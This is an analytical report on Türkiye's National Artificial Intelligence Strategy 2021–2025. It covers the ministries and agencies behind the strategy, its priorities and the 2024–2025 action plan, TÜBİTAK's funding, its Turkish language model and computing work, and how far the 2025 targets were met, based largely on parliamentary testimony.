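# Türkiye's Ministry of Industry and Technology and the National AI Strategy 2021–2025

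## What is the ministry, and how was Türkiye's first AI strategy written?

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 was Türkiye's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Industry and Technology in Ankara wrote it jointly with the Digital Transformation Office, an agency of the Turkish Presidency. The strategy ran from August 2021 to the end of 2025. It covered AI skills, research, data, regulation, international cooperation and the use of AI in government and business. On 18 August 2026 the government adopted a successor, an action plan for 2026–2030.

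The ministry and the Office wrote the strategy together, but only the ministry still exists. The President closed the Office in March 2025, nine months before the strategy expired. The ministry ended the period with more responsibility for AI than it had at the start.

### The ministry

The ministry is the government department for industrial and technology policy. Its affiliate TÜBİTAK, the Scientific and Technological Research Council of Türkiye, funds research in universities and companies and runs its own institutes, including one for AI. The ministry can therefore set a policy and have TÜBİTAK carry out much of it. Mehmet Fatih Kacır was the minister in December 2025, when the ministry's AI role last changed.

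One directorate has handled AI throughout, known in 2021 as the General Directorate of National Technology. *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2021-2025* (2021), the full Turkish text of the strategy from the Digital Transformation Office (CBDDO in Turkish), put the directorate's Department of Digital Technologies in charge of coordinating AI projects with industry. On 24 December 2025 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan signed Decree 191, which renamed the directorate the General Directorate of National Technology and Artificial Intelligence. According to the entry on the decree in Digital Policy Alert's *Turkiye* series, the directorate now formulates and implements AI policy, supports AI research, develops a national data centre and cloud infrastructure, and sets certification standards for data centres. Kacır said it would also coordinate national AI governance, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye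 broadens tech governance with new AI directorates* (2025).

### The Digital Transformation Office and its heir

Erdoğan created the Office by Presidential Decree No. 1 in July 2018, as Türkiye moved to a presidential system, and it answered directly to him. According to Sayıştay (2025), the Turkish court of accounts, its duties were to lead the digital transformation of public administration, mediate online government services, improve cybersecurity, and pioneer and coordinate AI in priority public-sector projects. Its AI mandate so covered the state, not the wider economy. The Office had 121 staff and spent about 708 million lira, according to the audit for 2024. Its AI department also built its own models to detect COVID-19 in X-ray and CT images, and worked with Gazi University on a system to help doctors find anomalies in brain scans.

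Erdoğan closed the Office by Decree 183. Sayıştay gives the date as 28 March 2024, but the year must be a mistake for 2025, because the same report shows a full year of spending in 2024 and money carried over into 2025. The lower-numbered Decree 177 also dates from January 2025. The auditors name no successor, and it is unclear who held the Office's AI duties for the next nine months.

Since December 2025, the Cyber Security Directorate, which is part of the Presidency, has been responsible for AI in the public sector. Erdoğan signed Decree 192 on the same day as the ministry's decree, setting up a General Directorate of Public Artificial Intelligence inside the cybersecurity body. According to Digital Policy Alert, the new unit's tasks include legislative work on AI in the public sector, rules for data governance, quality standards for the data that public AI systems use, and a shared data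 space. The law firm Kolcuoğlu Demirkan Koçaklı, in *Amendment To The Duties And Responsibilities Of The Cyber Security Presidency* (2026), explains the move as an attempt to handle cybersecurity, the digital state and public-sector AI as one subject. Tuncel (2026), in *New Authority And Structural Changes Regarding The Cyber Security Presidency*, counts four new units for AI and digital government, and adds that the body may now found companies and open offices abroad.

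The old split therefore survived the closure, with the ministry responsible for AI in the economy and a presidential body responsible for AI in the public sector. But their responsibilities overlap. Both decrees assign the preparation of AI policies and strategies, and the cybersecurity body's decree covers *national* strategies and action plans, not only those for the public sector.

### Two policies behind the strategy

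The split comes from two policies that the drafters had to serve at once. "Digital Turkey" is a vision of a country that competes globally by using digital technology, raising productivity and extracting value from data. The National Technology Initiative (*Millî Teknoloji Hamlesi*) aims to develop critical technologies at home, for both prosperity and national security. The drafters present it as an objection to monopolies in science and technology.

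For AI, the first policy implies adoption in every part of social and economic life, whoever built the system, while the second implies favouring Turkish products. CBDDO treats these as a single goal, and they often are, as when the strategy promises to give priority to locally developed AI in public procurement. But they can conflict, because a ministry that wants the best available system quickly may have to buy it abroad. None of the measures specifies which aim should give way then.

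The Eleventh Development Plan (the government's multi-year economic plan) and the ministry's own 2023 Industry and Technology Strategy had both classed AI as a critical technology. The Presidency then formally ordered the Office and the ministry to write a strategy jointly, under Measure 473.1 of its annual programme for 2021.

### Interviews, workshops and foreign models

The National AI Strategy 2021–2025 describes in some detail how it was written, including how many bodies the drafters interviewed and how many attended two workshops that the Office and the ministry coordinated.

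| Type of participant | Interviews | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency and its affiliates | 7 | public institutions: 40 in all |
| Ministries | 16 | |
| Bodies affiliated to ministries | 13 | |
| Private sector | 38 | 38 |
| Universities | 26 | 26 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 3 | 4 |

The list of interviews ends with 103 "domain experts in different disciplines", and the six rows above also add up to 103. That may be a coincidence, but the experts may be the people who spoke for those organisations. If so, the consultation was half as large as it first appears.

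The workshops were meant to identify Türkiye's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in AI. The drafters also took part in ten other national workshops and studies, and surveyed companies in technology parks and companies with research centres about their AI work. Civil society had a small role, accounting for three of the organisations interviewed and four of the 108 workshop participants.

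The drafters also counted more than 60 countries that had published AI strategies, beginning with the United States, South Korea and China in 2016, and exchanged views with international organisations and with experts from four of those countries. They used the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI, a European Commission review of strategies in the European Union, and the World Economic Forum's guide to writing a national strategy. They also studied how international rankings from Oxford Insights, Stanford University and Tortoise Media compared countries, and a place in the top 20 of such indices later became one of the strategy's goals. From within Türkiye, they used a 2020 report by the Turkish Informatics Association, in which the association had called for work on an AI ecosystem, on domestic technology, and on law and ethics.

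From this reading they identified six areas in which governments were acting on AI. In turning these into priorities, they split the area covering research and data infrastructure in two, and merged managing AI's effect on jobs with transforming institutions. The area called "an appropriate ethical and legal framework" became a priority on regulating to speed up socioeconomic adaptation. This is a noticeable shift of emphasis, since the new title describes rules as a way of helping society keep up with AI.

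Presidential Circular 2021/18, dated 20 August 2021, put the strategy into effect in the administration, and the strategy was released to the public on 24 August. The official English version, CBDDO's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), is shorter than the Turkish one. It keeps the objectives and goals but omits all the individual measures, so readers who don't know Turkish learn little about how the goals were to be met.

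### Six priorities and 119 measures

The strategy's vision was to create value on a global scale through "an agile and sustainable AI ecosystem". It had six priorities, 24 objectives and 119 measures, with numerical targets for each priority. The measures were divided as follows.

| Priority | Objectives | Measures | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train AI experts and increase employment | 4 | 25 | Bring talented foreigners and migrants into AI jobs |
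| 2. Support research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 4 | 22 | Run a competition to produce a global brand in Turkish language processing |
| 3. Widen access to data and technical infrastructure | 4 | 14 | Build a "Public Data Space" for secure sharing between public bodies |
| 4. Regulate to speed up socioeconomic adaptation | 4 | 17 | Prepare rules for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new products |
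| 5. Strengthen international cooperation | 3 | 11 | Draw on the experience of Turkish experts living abroad |
| 6. Speed up structural and workforce transformation | 5 | 30 | Keep an inventory of AI projects in central and local government |

Nearly half the measures fall under the first and last priorities, which are mostly about people and organisations. Three measures deal with computing power: an inventory of the high-performance computers that public bodies and universities already had, a plan to share them and add capacity where needed, and support for joint facilities. The emphasis on people and organisations was plausible in 2021, before large language models made access to computing a central concern of AI policy.

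The "Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories" show how a measure was meant to reach the body that would carry it out. Under Objective 6.3, part of Priority 6, the TÜBİTAK AI Institute was to work across sectors and speed up the growth of Turkish AI. The third measure under that objective was to set up the laboratories, in which public bodies and companies would invest together. Like the other measures, it has no deadline or budget of its own and does not name the body responsible. The governance chapter places the laboratories inside the TÜBİTAK institute and makes the ministry's Department of Digital Technologies their coordinator. An organisation with a problem would use the laboratories to define it, obtain and label data, meet specialists, and develop and test a system on dedicated infrastructure.

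This measure can be traced because it was one of the strategy's flagship projects, but many others can't be. For example, the measure on remote and part-time work for AI experts could be the responsibility of any of several ministries. The drafters left this open deliberately. They called the strategy exploratory, expected to revise it, and wanted ministries to settle the details in later action plans. This flexibility made sense for a fast-moving technology, but it also meant that in August 2021 nobody outside government could have said who would be at fault if a given measure failed.

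### Who was to steer

The drafters designed a governance mechanism with two layers to fill that gap.

The upper, political layer was a National AI Strategy Steering Committee, chaired by the Vice President of Türkiye. It would choose which ministries had to write action plans, keep those plans consistent and monitor the results. The head of the Digital Transformation Office and a deputy minister from the Ministry of Industry and Technology would attend every meeting. Deputy ministers from other ministries and the president of the Council of Higher Education would attend when the agenda concerned them. Each ministry responsible for an action plan would run a coordination group of the public bodies involved. People from companies, universities and civil society had their own advisory group, which could make suggestions to the committee.

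The Office and the ministry, which wrote the strategy together, would divide the work in its lower, administrative and technical layer. The Office would run a "Public AI Ecosystem" to follow the AI projects of ministries and municipalities, support them with guides and provide infrastructure for sensitive data. The ministry would coordinate the laboratories at TÜBİTAK for industry and other sectors. Five working groups on infrastructure, data governance, human resources, law and ethics, and trustworthy AI would write guidance and report to the committee.

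The secretariat is the weak point. According to CBDDO, the Office and the ministry share that role, and the same two bodies coordinated the action plans and led the main projects. The committee would therefore have relied for information on the organisations whose work it was supposed to judge. A strong Vice President could make up for this, but the design included no independent evaluator.

Türkiye's entry in the OECD's policy database, *National AI Strategy* (2025), names the Vice President as responsible for implementation, estimates spending at €12.5 million a year and reports that a monitoring mechanism exists. But the mechanism it describes, Objective 2.1, covers public subsidies for AI and how to monitor them, not the strategy as a whole.

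### Reception

SETA, an Ankara think tank generally regarded as close to the government, published an early assessment. Its *Turkey's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* welcomed the strategy as a roadmap for the country's entry into the global AI race. SETA thought the emphasis on governance and on involving varied stakeholders in decisions set the strategy apart from those of other countries.

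The praise for governance is fair as a judgment of the design, since the Turkish text explains who would sit on which body. The claim of distinctiveness is harder to accept, because the drafters' own survey of foreign strategies found that all of them stressed cooperation between the actors in the field. It is also generous to say that outsiders participated in decisions when their role was to advise a committee of officials.

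SETA raised no criticisms, and its commentary does not mention surveillance. None of the strategy's 119 measures deals with facial recognition, police use of AI or limits on how the state may monitor its citizens, although the strategy encourages AI in city services and easier data sharing between public bodies. The drafters acknowledged in their introduction that AI raises privacy and national security concerns. Under the strategy's privacy principle, the origin and use of personal data should always be open to audit, but the drafters only "expected" developers and users of AI to take the principles as a reference. They also promised technical audits of AI systems in one measure, but did not specify whether these would cover the security services.

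## What did the 2024–2025 action plan order, and what did the ministry and TÜBİTAK do?

In July 2024 the ministry and the Digital Transformation Office published a new list of 71 actions for the strategy's last two years. Mehmet Haklıdır, director of the TÜBİTAK AI Institute, explained why when the parliamentary commission on AI visited TÜBİTAK in February 2025. According to the parliament's transcript of the visit, Türkiye Büyük Millet Meclisi's *TÜBİTAK Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025), he said that generative AI had changed the field since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that AI plays a large part in the government's new Twelfth Development Plan. He called the result a focused one-year plan and said that the Steering Committee met every three months to review progress.

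### A shorter list with named owners

The official Turkish text, *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı*, is a single table. AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024) is an unofficial English translation that covers every action. Every priority has fewer actions than in the 2021 list. The counts in the last column below include actions that two or more bodies lead jointly.

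| Priority | Measures in 2021 | Actions in 2024 | Most frequent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts and employment | 25 | 20 | Ministry of National Education (10) |
| 2. Research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 22 | 11 | Ministry of Industry and Technology (6) |
| 3. Data and technical infrastructure | 14 | 4 | TÜBİTAK (3) |
| 4. Regulation for socioeconomic adaptation | 17 | 11 | TÜBİTAK (4) |
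| 5. International cooperation | 11 | 6 | Digital Transformation Office (4) |
| 6. Structural and workforce transformation | 30 | 19 | TÜBİTAK (5) |

Of the plan's 71 actions, TÜBİTAK leads or co-leads 18, the ministry 15, the Office 14 and the Ministry of National Education 12. The ministry and TÜBİTAK, its research council, share three, so between them they lead or co-lead 30.

The plan named a lead for each action, which fixed the main weakness of the 2021 text, where most measures had no owner. But the lead for action 6.4, on AI projects in public bodies, is "all relevant institutions", so in practice no specific institution is responsible. Actions 1.9 and 6.15 assign the same occupational standards to the same authority in nearly the same words. When the President closed the Office eight months after the plan came out, six actions lost their only lead and eight more lost one of several.

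No action has a published deadline, budget or indicator. The table has columns only for the priority, the lead, the other bodies involved and the wording of the action. Action 1.2, for example, requires TÜBİTAK to support more researchers, but gives neither a starting number nor a target. The Steering Committee presumably had some measure of progress for its quarterly meetings, but it did not publish one.

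### What was new

Esin's *2024-2025 Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence Strategy Published*, a law firm's summary for its clients, highlights 14 actions. Most concern rules, audits and certificates. None concerns language models or computing, although these two areas were the main change for the ministry and TÜBİTAK.

In 2021 the drafters wanted a competition to produce a global brand in Turkish language processing. In 2024 they told the ministry and TÜBİTAK to develop a Turkish large language model themselves, with help from a community of volunteers (action 2.2). A committee of experts would set technical and ethical standards for Turkish generative models (2.1), and national competitions would encourage applications (2.3). The bodies assigned to help the committee include the Turkish Language Association, the Turkish Historical Society and the state institution for manuscripts, so the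 drafters evidently saw the model as both a cultural and a technical project. They also wanted training data from the Turkic republics and hoped those countries would use the model (5.2).

Only four actions remain under data and infrastructure, even though generative AI prompted the revision, but at least one of them is large. Action 3.1 requires the Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure and TÜBİTAK to determine what processors Türkiye needs to become "a global player" in AI, and then to build up the capacity.

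### The TÜBİTAK AI Institute

Work on founding the Institute began in 2019. At a two-day workshop in 2020, participants commented on the draft strategy and the Institute's business model. The strategy and the Institute both started in 2021. The Institute is the newest of six institutes in BİLGEM, TÜBİTAK's research centre for computing and information security. Haklıdır gave the visiting members of parliament no figures for the Institute's staff or budget.

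He said that, unlike TÜBİTAK's other institutes, this one is meant more to connect people who already work on AI than to develop the technology with its own researchers. University laboratories and start-ups affiliate with it as "research departments" in six fields: manufacturing, farming and food, climate change, finance, e-commerce and education.

The Institute's main tool is the "1711" calls, a series of joint calls with companies that began in 2022. A company with a problem forms a consortium with a technology provider, usually a small firm, and a university or public research centre. The Institute joins the consortium, and TÜBİTAK pays part of the cost. UNCTAD's *Contribution by Türkiye to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a submission to a United Nations panel, reports 43 projects and a little over $5.31 million between 2022 and 2024. That is about $123,000 per project, enough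 for a prototype and a few salaries. The submission lists a ministry official as its contact.

In one of the 43 projects, for example, the start-up DataFors and Boğaziçi University set out to help Gediz Elektrik, an electricity distributor, decide where to put transformers and how large to make them. They planned to base these decisions on forecasts of demand across its network, and also to predict faults before customers lost power. If the method worked, other distributors could use it too. The project was still under way in February 2025, and Haklıdır had no results to report, such as fewer outages or money saved.

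A sister institute in BİLGEM built MUHAFIZ, a system that checks customs declarations for the Ministry of Trade. According to Haklıdır, an officer takes about 20 minutes to check each declaration, while the system takes milliseconds and is 99% accurate. It once flagged a shipment of shoes, and officers found only right shoes in the boxes. The importer was apparently bringing in the left ones separately to pay less tax. After the earthquakes of February 2023, the same institute's face recognition system matched photographs of children in hospital with notices of missing children and helped reunite 456 of them with their families.

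These are TÜBİTAK's own accounts of its work, and Haklıdır described no independent test. He also said that TÜBİTAK's speech recognition had drafted parliament's transcripts since October 2024 with 98–99% accuracy. Stenographers correct the drafts, but parliament's transcript of his talk still has "transforty AI" where he must have said "trustworthy AI".

In its submission to UNCTAD, the ministry reported that companies' data are often fragmented and hard to obtain, which delays projects considerably, and that organisations distrust AI systems whose workings they can't see. The Institute now puts data preparation specialists on its projects and favours models that people can interpret.

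The Sectoral Co-Creation Laboratories, promised in 2021, have made less progress. Action 6.13 orders TÜBİTAK to set them up with joint funding, so they evidently did not exist in their intended form by mid-2024. In the 2025 submission, the ministry still lists them among the things its policy "foresees".

### Where most of the money went

The 1711 calls account for a small part of TÜBİTAK's spending on AI. Its president, Orhan Aydın, told the MPs that over five years it had given 4.76 billion lira to 2,120 AI projects in companies, and 1.51 billion lira to 815 in universities and public bodies. The 43 joint projects would be about 2% of the number of company projects. Most support therefore went through TÜBİTAK's ordinary research programmes, where companies and academics largely choose their own subjects.

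TÜBİTAK also supported 477 new companies that work on AI or use it in their products, with 539 million lira. It gave founders grants until 2023. Since then, a TÜBİTAK fund has bought 3% of each company for 900,000 lira, which values each new company at 30 million lira. Turkish organisations also won €38.7 million from the European Union's research programme for AI work in 44 projects. Of the 47 organisations, 43 were private companies.

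MPs asked what the country got in return. Hasan Öztürk, an opposition member and computer engineer, complained that too few patents become products. A TÜBİTAK official replied that its main support for companies had raised their net sales by 35% and their research spending by 42%. But these figures cover companies in every field, so we can't tell from them whether the money for AI was well spent. TÜBİTAK's management institute had by then developed a survey to measure the social and economic effects of AI in five areas, as action 4.10 required, and sent it to public bodies and research organisations. It expected the first results within three or four months.

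### The Turkish language model

The AI Institute is building the model with TÜBİTAK's own money. This is in some tension with its stated purpose of connecting other people's work, but Haklıdır says universities and companies need a common base to build on. He gave the example of banks, which could each spend heavily on training a model for a customer chatbot and gain no advantage over their rivals, or could all start from the Institute's model and add their own financial data. The Institute was already working with eight banks through an agreement with Türkiye's credit bureau.

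The team uses open-source software but trains only on Turkish text that it has cleaned itself. Haklıdır defended the expense by arguing that a foreign company could one day refuse Türkiye its technology and that existing models are trained on too little Turkish. He put Turkish at 1.6% of ChatGPT's training data, based on leaked figures, and 2% of the data for Google's Gemini. As a result, he argued, the models often translate from English and give American answers to questions about culture.

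The first argument is stronger. A small share of a very large collection can still be a lot of Turkish. Training data are counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If 2% of a 15-trillion-token collection were Turkish, that would be 300 billion tokens, as many as the Institute expected to have.

It is unclear how far the training had got. Haklıdır first told the MPs that the team had trained the model on 300 billion tokens, but later the same day he said it expected to reach 300 billion in mid-February. He wanted to reach a trillion tokens by about November 2025 and have a model that could also handle images and sound by then.

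The trillion is hard to reconcile with his other figures. The team had already collected nearly a trillion tokens from the web, which he estimated was almost all the Turkish text there, but only about 300 billion remained after cleaning. The rest would have to come from elsewhere. The Institute had begun transcribing the education ministry's teaching videos and was talking to the Anadolu news agency, the state broadcaster TRT and the National Library. It is doubtful that such archives hold another 700 billion usable tokens.

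In its 2025 submission, the ministry describes the model as already existing and calls it the first foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) trained fully on Turkish data. Neither the ministry nor Haklıdır gives the number of parameters, test results or a release date. Readers therefore can't judge from their accounts whether the model handles Turkish better than foreign models do, which was half the argument for building it.

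The ministry has nevertheless opened a grant programme for adapting the model to finance, education, health, industry and public services. The grants cover half of each project's cost, up to $1.23 million, and the ministry expected more than 20 large applications. If it paid the maximum to 20 of them, it would spend about $25 million, nearly five times the budget of the 43 joint projects.

Smaller models were also in progress. One was for Pardus, the national version of the Linux operating system, which many users find harder to repair than Windows. The model would first answer their questions and later fix problems by itself. Another project, with the education ministry, would help teachers prepare lesson plans that follow the Turkish curriculum.

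### ARF and the supply of processors

The national supercomputer ARF shares its name with Cahit Arf, a Turkish mathematician who gave a public lecture on thinking machines in 1958. It was already running when the MPs saw it in February 2025. According to the ministry's submission to UNCTAD, it has more than 80,000 processor cores, 312 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) and 14 petabytes of storage. The ministry gives the same three figures for TRUBA, TÜBİTAK's computing service for researchers, so both sets of figures probably describe the same machines. More than 6,000 registered users have free access.

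TÜBİTAK has since installed another 192 Nvidia H200 GPUs, bringing the total to about 500. This is the clearest case of delivery on computing. The purchase came before the completion of the study meant to guide it, an analysis of processor needs under action 3.1 that the ministry reported was still under way.

Mehmet Mirat Satoğlu, who runs TÜBİTAK's computing centre, told the MPs that a single project with 1,700 GPUs costs about $60 million and that 50,000 GPUs would cost $2.5 billion. At the 1,700-GPU project's price per GPU, the 192 new ones would cost roughly $7 million. He was encouraged by the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model he said ran on 2,000 GPUs, which is four times as many as TÜBİTAK has.

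The MPs were worried about an American export rule, soon to take effect, that would limit how many advanced chips Türkiye could buy. Haklıdır answered that the limit of 50,000 GPUs a year was far above anything Türkiye planned to buy. He was right about the numbers, since only 500 GPUs were installed and the constraint was money. Utku Çakırözer, an opposition member, thought TÜBİTAK's officials were too relaxed about the restrictions and asked why Türkiye was subject to them at all.

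Researchers can also use part of MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. Türkiye is a partner in the machine, and Satoğlu put its share at about 10%. BİLGEM had begun to design a Turkish GPU and was working on its first architectures, and the ministry intended to buy a quantum computer with at least 20 qubits.

### Talent and education

The TechVisa programme, which helps foreign technology workers move to Türkiye, began before the action plan required the ministry to use it for AI (action 1.1). Between September 2022 and the 2025 submission, 76 AI experts applied, about two a month, and the ministry found 70 of them technically eligible. It doesn't report how many of the 70 came or stayed. The ministry also approved 14 AI start-ups in 2024.

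TÜBİTAK's programme for leading researchers abroad, many of them Turkish, has brought 42 AI specialists to universities and research centres in Türkiye. Action 1.2 called for more money and more researchers, but Aydın gave no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether either rose. Ayyüce Türkeş Taş, another MP, asked whether successful Turks in America had to move at all or could help from there. Aydın pointed to programmes for short stays and remote work.

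More people passed through the training courses for students.

| Programme | Reported enrolment or completion |
|---|---|
| AI specialisation, National Technology Academy | 500 completed in 2023–24; 560 enrolled in 2024–25 |
| Sector on Campus, all subjects | more than 16,000 students in over 600 courses |
| Sector on Campus, AI courses only | nearly 2,000 students in 59 courses |
| AI contests at the TEKNOFEST technology festival | more than 14,000 applications in 2024 |

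The specialisation programme is the closest match to action 1.6, on practical training before a first job. It gives students an industry mentor, an internship and a project. In Sector on Campus, which the ministry runs with the Council of Higher Education, company employees teach university courses. The ministry counts participants in both programmes but publishes no figures on how many then found work in AI, although employment was one of the two aims of the strategy's first priority. Action 1.7 required the ministry to set standards for private schools that sell AI certificates, but its submission doesn't mention any.

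TÜBİTAK supports science competitions and the DENEYAP technology workshops for younger pupils, and offers students scholarships from the bachelor's degree to the doctorate, including doctorates in industry. Aydın mentioned all of these to the MPs but did not say how many people took part because of AI. The Ministry of National Education was responsible for most of the school curriculum, including a new AI course for secondary schools, AI workshops in the centres for gifted pupils, and teacher training.

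### AI within industrial policy

The AI programmes are part of a larger effort to make advanced technology in Türkiye. The ministry's 2030 Industry and Technology Strategy, published in March 2025, promotes open-source software such as Pardus in public bodies and calls for stronger computing networks for education and research. It also supports joint projects between competing companies in chip design, satellites, hydrogen energy and navigation.

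Aydın told the MPs how companies were supposed to move from one kind of state support to the next. TÜBİTAK funds research up to a certain stage, and the ministry then offers much larger investment incentives through two programmes. HIT-30 supports high technology and is also open to foreign investors, while HAMLE supports making priority products in Türkiye. He did not say how much either programme had offered or paid, and he named no AI company that had moved from TÜBİTAK funding to the ministry's incentives.

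Beyond research grants, the ministry wants Turkish companies to build a national map and navigation service, a search engine and social media platforms, so that the data and profits stay in the country. The navigation service would use the Turkish language model. The 2025 submission describes all of these plans in the future tense and gives no budget or date for them.

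## Were the 2025 targets met, and what replaced the strategy?

The National AI Strategy 2021–2025 set seven high-level targets for the end of 2025. Türkiye seems to have met one of them, an unquantified promise to take part in international rule-making. It was well short of two others when officials last gave figures, and most of the rest have no figures available. Neither the ministry nor the Presidency appears to have published a final account.

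Most of the evidence comes from the parliamentary transcript of 4 February 2025, when officials from the Digital Transformation Office appeared before the commission on AI (TBMM, *Tutanak Dergisi*, 2025). The strategy still had eleven months to run, so some results may have improved afterwards.

| Target for 2025 | Best evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes 5% of GDP | No measurement; an official hoped to get there, but "maybe not in 2025" | Probably missed |
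| 50,000 people work in AI | No published count | Unknown |
| 1,000 people work on AI in central and local government | No published count | Unknown |
| 10,000 people hold graduate degrees in AI | 3,301 theses by February 2025 | Probably missed |
| Turkish AI gets priority in public procurement | Five research projects for public bodies under way; no purchasing figures | Unknown |
| Türkiye contributes to international rules on trustworthy AI and data sharing | Officials helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention | Met, though the target had no threshold |
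| Türkiye ranks in the top 20 of AI indices | Oxford Insights: 53rd of 188; Tortoise Media: 34th of 83 (both 2024) | Missed in 2024 |

There are more graduates than theses, because some Turkish master's programmes don't require a thesis. But there would have to be three times as many graduates as theses to reach the target. When Yunus Emre, an opposition MP, asked how many students the state had sent abroad to train as AI lecturers, the officials didn't know and offered to ask the Council of Higher Education.

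There is only indirect evidence on whether the target of 50,000 AI jobs was met. The Office counted 1,004 AI start-ups, which would need about 50 AI workers each to meet the target on their own. Banks, factories and defence companies also employ AI workers, so the target was within reach, but nobody seems to have counted these workers.

The five projects in the procurement row come from a TÜBİTAK call that began in 2023, in which public bodies describe a problem and researchers build a system for it. The first round drew 26 applications and offered 10 million lira per project. In the second, 16 public bodies applied for up to 15 million lira each. These are research grants, so we can't tell from them whether a ministry buying an ordinary AI product would favour a Turkish one.

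To reach the top 20, Türkiye would have had to climb 33 places in the Oxford index and 14 in the Tortoise index within a year. The drafters had also studied Stanford University's rankings. According to *‘A cultural shift’* (2025), from TRT World, the state broadcaster's English-language service, Stanford's 2025 report highlighted Türkiye's advances. That does not show that Türkiye ranked in the top 20 overall, and the Office gave the MPs no Stanford rank.

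### What would 5% of GDP mean?

The National AI Strategy 2021–2025 states in a single sentence its target of raising AI's contribution to GDP to 5%. That sentence gives no starting figure and doesn't define "contribution". Türkiye's GDP in 2025 was roughly $1.5–1.6 trillion, so 5% would be $75–80 billion.

The jobs target makes it unlikely that the word refers only to the output of people and companies that make AI. If 50,000 workers produced $75 billion, each would account for $1.5 million a year, many times the output of an average Turkish worker.

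It could also include the extra output of every company that uses AI, which is evidently what the officials meant. Furkan Civelek, who ran the Office's digital transformation department, told the MPs that 5% was a very high share and that productivity gains in government alone could not achieve it. The strategy relied on private companies becoming more productive, and he thought they first needed better data and cheaper access to GPUs.

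Only 7.5% of enterprises used AI in 2025, according to official statistics reported in Daily Sabah's *AI use rises in Türkiye*. Large companies are more likely to use AI than small ones, so the users produce more than 7.5% of GDP. If their share were a third, AI would have to account for 15% of their output to contribute 5% of GDP, which is hard to believe at such an early stage.

The published estimates are forecasts of what AI could add to Türkiye's economy. Implement Consulting Group's *Yapay Zekanın Türkiye'deki Ekonomik Potansiyeli* puts the potential gain from generative AI at 5% of annual GDP if Türkiye adopts it widely. The parliamentary commission later wrote that generative AI alone could add $50–60 billion a year within ten years. The two figures may be the same estimate, since $55 billion was about 5% of Türkiye's GDP in 2023.

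Neither forecast is evidence that Türkiye met a 2025 target, though it is easy to mistake them for that. At the hearing, Jülide Sarıeroğlu, the commission's deputy chair, recalled that TÜBİTAK had presented a 5% contribution the previous day as a ten-year goal. She treated it as the same 5%, and Civelek did not correct her.

### Who asked for results?

A year earlier, Emre had sent the ministry eight written questions, including what AI had contributed to industry and employment and whether anyone had estimated its yearly economic potential. The ministry answered all eight together in January 2024, in *7/7805 Esas Sayılı Yazılı Soru Önergesine İlişkin Cevaplar* (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, 2024). It described its programmes at length but gave no estimate of that potential.

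It did report that TÜBİTAK had supported 3,876 academic and public-sector AI projects and 2,389 researchers with 14.3 billion lira in 2024 prices. But these figures cover the period since 2002, so they are of little use for judging what changed after 2021.

At the hearing in February 2025, Yusuf Tancan, the Office's acting head, told MPs that the government had completed 60% of its first action plan, which covered 2021–2024. Several MPs asked about the other 40%. Officials had dropped some of the remaining actions, including a few that were partly done, because the technology had made them pointless. They had revised others and moved them into the 2024–2025 action plan.

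When Sarıeroğlu asked which areas had fallen behind, Civelek talked about the successes, especially education and training, and named no failed action. He was more candid about the public sector in general, saying it was "not in great shape", that public bodies were only beginning to understand AI, and that they badly needed specialists.

The 60% figure is the share of tasks completed, so it doesn't show whether the seven targets were met. Completing a task such as holding a seminar doesn't necessarily create jobs in AI.

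Testimony in TBMM also casts some doubt on how closely anyone was monitoring progress. Tancan told MPs that the Steering Committee had met four times so far, but a day earlier Haklıdır of TÜBİTAK had told them that it met every three months. Quarterly meetings since August 2021 would have totalled about 14, so both can be right only if the quarterly meetings started recently.

A week after the hearing, Mustafa Sarıgül (2025), an MP from the opposition Republican People's Party, sent the ministry the most direct questions yet. He listed all seven targets and asked about five of them: AI's contribution to GDP at the end of 2024, the number of people working in AI, the number in public bodies, Türkiye's rank in the indices, and what the government had done to favour Turkish AI in procurement. He put four of these questions to Vice President Cevdet Yılmaz and also asked him how far the government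 had carried out the strategy. In a third letter, Sarıgül asked the education minister about AI in schools and teacher training.

It is unclear whether any of the three replied. The Office had already given parliament the rankings, but answers on jobs and GDP would have been new.

TMMOB (2026), the union of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers, objected on 1 April 2026 that the parliamentary commission's report did not say how far Türkiye had met the strategy's targets. TMMOB considered it very risky to plan new actions without that information. It also asked how the commission could forecast $50–60 billion a year from generative AI when nobody had established whether the earlier 5% target was met.

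Its more specific questions were whether any Turkish AI product had become a recognised brand, how many scientists had returned from abroad and what they had produced, and what had happened to the promised seal for trustworthy AI.

TMMOB has a stake in this, since it demands in the same text that the state let it set standards for AI products and approve them. But that doesn't weaken its complaint about the missing results, because the government chose these targets and had four years to collect the numbers.

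### What the government says it built

The officials could point to more progress in individual projects than in national totals. Their best-documented example is a system that reads mammograms. The Office tested it on data from more than 700,000 people and reported that it found 87% of cancers (sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90% of women without cancer (specificity). The Ministry of Health has used it in its cancer screening programme since February 2024, and the Office released the models as open source.

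These results are useful, but they also show why a radiologist still has to check the images. If 60 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer, the system would find 52 of them and also flag about 990 healthy women, so only one flagged woman in 20 would have cancer.

The Turkish Brain Project, the Office's system for brain scans, was in use at three university hospitals in Ankara and received a patent in September 2024. TMMOB asked whether anyone had extended its use or assessed its effects. Tancan said the scientific reporting was still under way.

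In education, the Office counted 25 undergraduate and 357 graduate programmes in AI, and 1,326 academics working in the field. It had also brought together 226 student clubs from 110 universities, with more than 60,000 members. TMMOB replied that none of the new undergraduate departments had accreditation yet, because they must first produce graduates, and that nobody knew whether those graduates would find work.

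Other promises from 2021 had been only partly kept. The Public Data Space was still a pilot with the statistical institute. The Office had written a 250-hour curriculum for training civil servants and had begun the training with a 140-hour workshop at the Ministry of National Defence.

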